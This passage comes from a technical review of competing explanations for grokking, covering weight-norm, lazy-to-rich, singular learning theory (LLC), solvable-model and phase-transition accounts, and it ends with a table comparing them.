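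Independent support is limited. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), which derives the delay from the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of memorizing and generalizing solutions, comes from the same small group. The closest outside test is *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026), which fixed the length of the network's hidden activation vectors, not its weights. In four comparisons with weight decay, unconstrained networks took on average 8 to 37 times as long to grok, counting only successful runs. But with neither weight decay nor normalized output weights, no constrained network generalized within 50,000 epochs. The constraint also changes the scale of the output, so Hampton and colleagues could not tell whether geometry or output scale caused the speedup.

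Under a simple version of the lazy-training account, multiplying the logits by 10 should make training lazier and the delay longer. But when Hampton and colleagues did this in unconstrained networks with weight decay and normalized output weights, the mean time to grok fell from 24,680 epochs to 9,420. This may be because they kept the learning rate the same, whereas Kumar and colleagues lower it when they raise α. Predicting the delay from output scale therefore requires knowing the rest of the training setup.

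### Delays that don't need a falling norm

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with penalties that favor other kinds of simplicity. One pushes many weights to zero, and another favors low-rank weight matrices, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns. Both produced grokking on addition modulo 97, and the weight norm often grew as the networks generalized. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the loss near the starting weights, the time needed after fitting the data is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). The 1/γ relation for weight decay is then one instance of a more general rule that a weak preference among solutions that all fit the data takes a long time to have an effect.

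The preference also has to suit the task. In one of their tasks, the model must recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. Many lists fit the measurements. The penalty that favors zeros eventually led to the correct list, but weight decay leads to the fitting list with the smallest norm, which is generally wrong even after longer training. With large initial weights and weak weight decay, the test error still changed abruptly as the norm fell, but the model didn't reach a good solution. A falling norm is therefore a useful guide only on tasks where the solution that generalizes is also the one with small weights, as Varma and colleagues found for circuits in modular addition.

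The delay in Gning and Dohmatob's solvable model needs no penalty at all, and they derive a formula for it. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one informative input equal to the label times a small number ε, and d inputs of pure noise. The noise inputs help the model fit the training data only because they correlate slightly with the labels by chance. The informative input's weight is a product of two trainable numbers, and its growth rate is proportional to its current size and to ε, which is why it grows so slowly at first. With n examples and no weight decay, the time to reach a given test accuracy is approximately

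T ≈ H / [2ε(1 − d/n)],

where H depends on the target accuracy and increases with the logarithm of 1 over the informative input's initial contribution. For 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, the delay is 500H time units. Making the signal ten times stronger cuts that to 50H. When Gning and Dohmatob simulated the training, the times agreed with the formula.

Weight decay lengthens the delay here, the opposite of its effect in *Omnigrok*, because it holds back the informative weight as well as the noise weights. Too much of it prevents the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. With ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 was enough to prevent grokking.

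The model is much simpler than a transformer learning arithmetic, since the informative feature is already among its inputs and training only has to increase that feature's weight. It also needs fewer noise inputs than examples. If there are more, the noise weights can fit every label exactly, no error remains to strengthen the informative weight, and test accuracy stays at chance. Networks trained on modular arithmetic memorize every training pair and still generalize later, so something else must keep changing their weights after memorization, such as weight decay or the small gradient that the usual classification loss leaves until rounding errors erase it.

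## What does the Bayesian account add, and what does it leave unexplained?

Researchers can test singular learning theory's claim that grokking ends in a solution with a lower local learning coefficient (LLC), because they can estimate the LLC of a trained network.

### Measuring the LLC in networks that grok

The usual estimate starts from the trained weights w*. A program takes a random walk through nearby weights that favors low loss, while a pull toward w* keeps the walk local. The estimate is

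λ̂ = nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at w*),

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the walk favors low loss. If the loss near w* is an ordinary bowl, each direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, so d directions give the correct value of d/2. Flat directions add nothing.

In a 2023 hackathon study of modular addition, the estimated LLC grew almost linearly with the modulus p in networks that generalized, and roughly as p² in networks trained on random tables, which they could only memorize. This makes sense if the LLC reflects how much a network has to store. A network that memorizes a random table has to store on the order of p² unrelated entries, while one that uses the rotation method only has to store the positions of p numbers on a few clocks.

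This is good evidence that the LLC can distinguish the two kinds of solution. But the memorizing networks had learned a different task, so they weren't earlier stages of the networks that generalized. Also, the quadratic pattern was clear only up to about p = 25.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, the first version of their basin-selection paper, derived formulas for the LLC. Their network has K hidden neurons that square their input. Each neuron has 2p incoming weights, one for every possible value of the two numbers, and p outgoing weights, one for every answer. One change to these 3p weights has no effect: doubling the incoming weights quadruples the neuron's output, and dividing the outgoing weights by four cancels that. So 3p − 1 directions per neuron matter. In the generic case, where no other changes cancel out,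 the LLC is half the total number of these directions:

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

With p = 97, each effective neuron, meaning one whose outgoing weights are not all zero, contributes 145 to the LLC. A network with 100 effective neurons has an LLC of 14,500, and one with 50 has an LLC of 7,250, so a network could lower its LLC by solving the task with fewer effective neurons.

The formulas alone don't show that this happens in grokking. For the memorizing stage, Cullen and colleagues freeze the incoming weights and obtain an LLC of at most pK/2. That is about a third of what the other formula gives when all K neurons are in use, so the memorizing solution could be the simpler one. But the two values aren't directly comparable, because freezing weights removes directions from the count. The derivation also assumes that the memorizing solution fits the whole table, including pairs outside the training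 set, which a network that has yet to grok doesn't do.

The case for a falling LLC therefore rests on measurements. Cullen and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53 and found that the estimated LLC closely followed the validation loss, although the estimate uses only training data. The hackathon study found the same pattern. The LLC estimate has a practical advantage over Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, which require knowing the finished circuit.

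The measured values are less certain than the pattern. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the final LLC grew in proportion to network width, even though networks of every width generalized. In the hackathon study, it grew more slowly than network size. The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. The estimator was designed for minima of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one.

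Lakkapragada checked the estimator on models with a known LLC. For low-rank linear networks, the main coefficients of the fitted curve were within about 15% of their theoretical values. For polynomial regression, the estimates were too low, probably because the estimator treated nearly flat directions as flat. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to an interval makes different coefficients equivalent, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

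Networks that generalize don't always have a lower LLC than networks that memorize. On a sinusoidal regression task, Lakkapragada found a lower LLC in a wide memorizing network than in a compact generalizing one. Those networks had different architectures, whereas grokking involves two solutions within one network.

### Stages in other networks

SLT's supporters also cite networks that learn in stages without grokking. When Chen and colleagues trained their small compression network with SGD, the loss paused at levels that matched known polygon solutions. Each later drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. So the solutions that dominate the posterior also shape training.

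In grokking, however, the local learning coefficient (LLC) falls. Chen and colleagues identify a falling LLC as the main obstacle to finding a Bayesian transition that underlies a transition in training. If two solutions fit equally well, the main terms of the free energy favor the simpler one, with the lower LLC, at every number of examples. Those terms therefore don't produce a switch between the solutions as the number of examples grows.

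A switch could still happen if the memorizing solution becomes more complex as the dataset grows. In the hackathon study, the LLC of memorizing networks was close to the number of memorized entries, apart from a constant, while the LLC of generalizing networks was about 8p. Ignoring the constant, memorization would become more complex than generalization beyond roughly 8p examples, which for p = 53 is 424 of the 2,809 pairs, or 15%. This is a rough extrapolation, and it departs from the standard formula, in which the LLC doesn't depend on the number of examples. But it would give a Bayesian reason for something like the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues found.

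The most ambitious measurements come from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights and used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model that matched those stages:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
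|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, using token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The last two skills in the table are parts of one circuit, whose components began to connect during the second stage, before this had any measurable effect on the model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues found a similar division into stages in a smaller transformer trained on regression problems, though simpler measures of the loss surface's curvature did not show clear boundaries between the stages there.

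The LLC can help researchers find changes they didn't know to look for. But the word "Drives" in the title of Hoogland and colleagues' paper is stronger than their experiments support. They found that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the model, and they leave establishing a causal link to future work. The LLC also fell during some stages, and they call a full theoretical account of those stages an open problem. This matters for grokking because the LLC falls there too.

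### Why the preference doesn't fix the timing

Even if the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, the posterior favors it throughout the plateau, so this can't explain when the network generalizes. Experiments support this objection. Liu and colleagues varied the initial weight scale, and Thilak and colleagues varied Adam's ε. Both changes affected whether and when networks generalized, but neither changed the posterior, which depends only on the data, the model and the prior. Kumar and colleagues' output multiplier provides less clear evidence, because it changes the function that each setting of the weights computes and therefore the posterior.

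Weight decay acts as a prior, since penalizing the squared weight norm has the same effect on the posterior as a Gaussian prior centered on zero. Stronger weight decay can therefore change which solution the posterior favors as well as how fast training moves toward it. The delay before generalization shortens as weight decay increases, but this alone is not evidence against a Bayesian account. In singular learning theory (SLT), however, an ordinary prior changes only the constant term in the free energy and does not change the local learning coefficient (LLC).

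A long delay can occur without two competing solutions. In Gning and Dohmatob's model with fewer noise inputs than examples, training leads to essentially one solution. If the weight on the informative input starts near zero, the model first approaches a saddle, where training slows before eventually moving on. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs, a signal of 0.01 and no weight decay, reducing the informative input's initial contribution from 1% of its final value to 0.01% adds about 2,300 time units to the delay by their formula, but doesn't change the posterior.

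Cullen and colleagues respond by using the LLC to rank the solutions and attributing the timing to optimization. The first version of their paper is less clear about this distinction. In it, they present grokking as a phase transition and propose that, once the training loss is near zero, noisy optimization drifts toward regions with a lower LLC. They clarify only in the list of limitations that they analyze which solution is selected, not the dynamics of SGD. In the later version, they drop "phase transition" from the title and make the distinction explicit.

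The first version also uses the LLC to explain why larger learning rates reduce the delay. Networks trained with larger learning rates had a lower peak LLC, which Cullen and colleagues interpret as a sign that training avoided sharp regions. A simpler explanation, which probably accounts for at least part of the effect, is that larger steps cover the same distance in fewer updates.

The later version's position is reasonable, but it leaves the delay for other theories to explain. The proposed link between SGD and the posterior also doesn't cover all grokking, because it relies on the noise from training on random batches. Nanda and colleagues' network used every training pair at every step, and Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked under plain gradient descent, so neither case had this noise.

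### Could a barrier explain the wait?

A Bayesian account could be extended to explain the delay before a network generalizes. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point because small ice crystals tend to melt before growing. Similarly, a network might keep memorizing because the route to the better solution passes through regions with higher free energy. The height of this barrier would help determine the length of the delay.

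Lakkapragada tested whether the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, a related idea borrowed from the Arrhenius law in chemistry. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. In those networks, the logarithm of the time between memorizing and grokking was negatively related to the change in free energy, as expected. But the R² was low, so the change in free energy explained little of the variation in timing. The fit also leaves out networks that would have grokked later.

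A second test used 60 small compression networks like those of Chen and colleagues. The fitted slope had the opposite sign, positive, but became negative when Lakkapragada detected transitions with a different method. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

The Arrhenius law relates a reaction's speed to the height of its barrier, but neither test measured a barrier. Lakkapragada measured the difference between the start and the end, and two valleys can differ greatly in depth and still have a low pass between them. The weak result therefore doesn't rule out barriers, and Lakkapragada leaves a method for estimating them to future work.

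### Phase transitions outside SLT

One can reject SLT's account of the delay and still accept another theory that treats grokking as a phase transition. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interactions with their average effect. In a first-order transition, a new state appears at some distance from the old one and then overtakes it, as when water boils.

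In Rubin and colleagues' theory, each neuron at first fluctuates around a state that ignores the useful feature. With more data or less noise, a second state becomes equally probable, and some neurons specialize in the feature while others don't. They compare the specialized neurons in this mixed phase to droplets in vapor. With still more data or less noise, all the neurons specialize. In a calculation for addition modulo 401, the mixed phase began when the noise variance fell to about 0.227 and ended at about 0.175. The error shrank by about 30% over that range.

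They also trained 200 networks on a cubic function and found a transition near the predicted noise level. The transition became sharper as they scaled up the system. These networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a model with fixed features would need about 500,000. The theory thus explains in detail why learning features can produce a sudden change.

But the theory describes networks that have reached equilibrium, so it doesn't include training time. The modular addition calculation also uses every pair, so there are no unseen pairs for measuring delayed generalization. Like SLT, the theory better explains which solution a network is likely to have under given conditions than how long training takes to reach it.

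Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, studied transitions in training time itself. In their simplest model, positive examples lie to the right of a point g on a line, and negative examples lie to the left of −g. The model has to learn a boundary between them. Suppose the boundary starts too far to the right. Gradient descent moves it smoothly toward m, the average position of all the training examples. Training error reaches zero when the boundary passes s, the leftmost positive training example. Test error reaches zero only when it passes g. Without regularization, the delay between the two is

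t = ln[(s − m)/(g − m)].

With g = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the delay is 1.6 time units if m = 0 and about 6 if m = 0.099. If m is greater than 0.1, the boundary never moves far enough for the test error to reach zero.

Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition, in which the test error falls continuously to zero and then abruptly stops changing. The boundary moves at a smoothly changing speed, so nothing jumps inside the model. The model doesn't include feature learning, which they consider a crucial part of grokking in real networks. Still, it shows that "phase transition" can describe a feature of the test curve without any Bayesian switch.

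The term "phase transition" therefore conveys little until a researcher specifies what is changing and what controls the change. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) similarly argues that delayed generalization and sharp reorganization don't imply one particular kind of transition. It cites a rival account in which grokking resembles the slow relaxation of glass, and proposes comparing systems of different sizes to rule out a smooth change that only looks sharp.

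### How the accounts compare

Most of the accounts are compatible, because they explain different parts of grokking.

| Account | Which solution does training favor? | How long is the delay? | Why is the test curve steep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLT | The one with lower free energy | Free energy doesn't determine it | Posterior probability can switch quickly as data grow, but not on a fixed dataset |
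| Circuit efficiency | The circuit that produces large logits with small weights | As long as the generalizing circuit takes to develop | Weight decay removes the memorizing parts |
| Weight norm | The one that fits the data with smaller weights | Longer with weaker weight decay or a larger held norm | No specific answer |
| Lazy-to-rich training | The one that uses features suited to the task | Until the features change and the output layer uses them | Test loss falls as the features align with the task |
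| Slingshots and rounding errors | No general preference | Rounding can halt learning, and a slingshot can restart it | A spike can change the features abruptly |
| Mean-field theory | Specialized neurons, given enough data or low enough noise | No answer, because it describes equilibrium | A new state overtakes the old one as conditions change |
| Scoring thresholds | No answer | No general answer | Many examples cross the threshold at about the same time |
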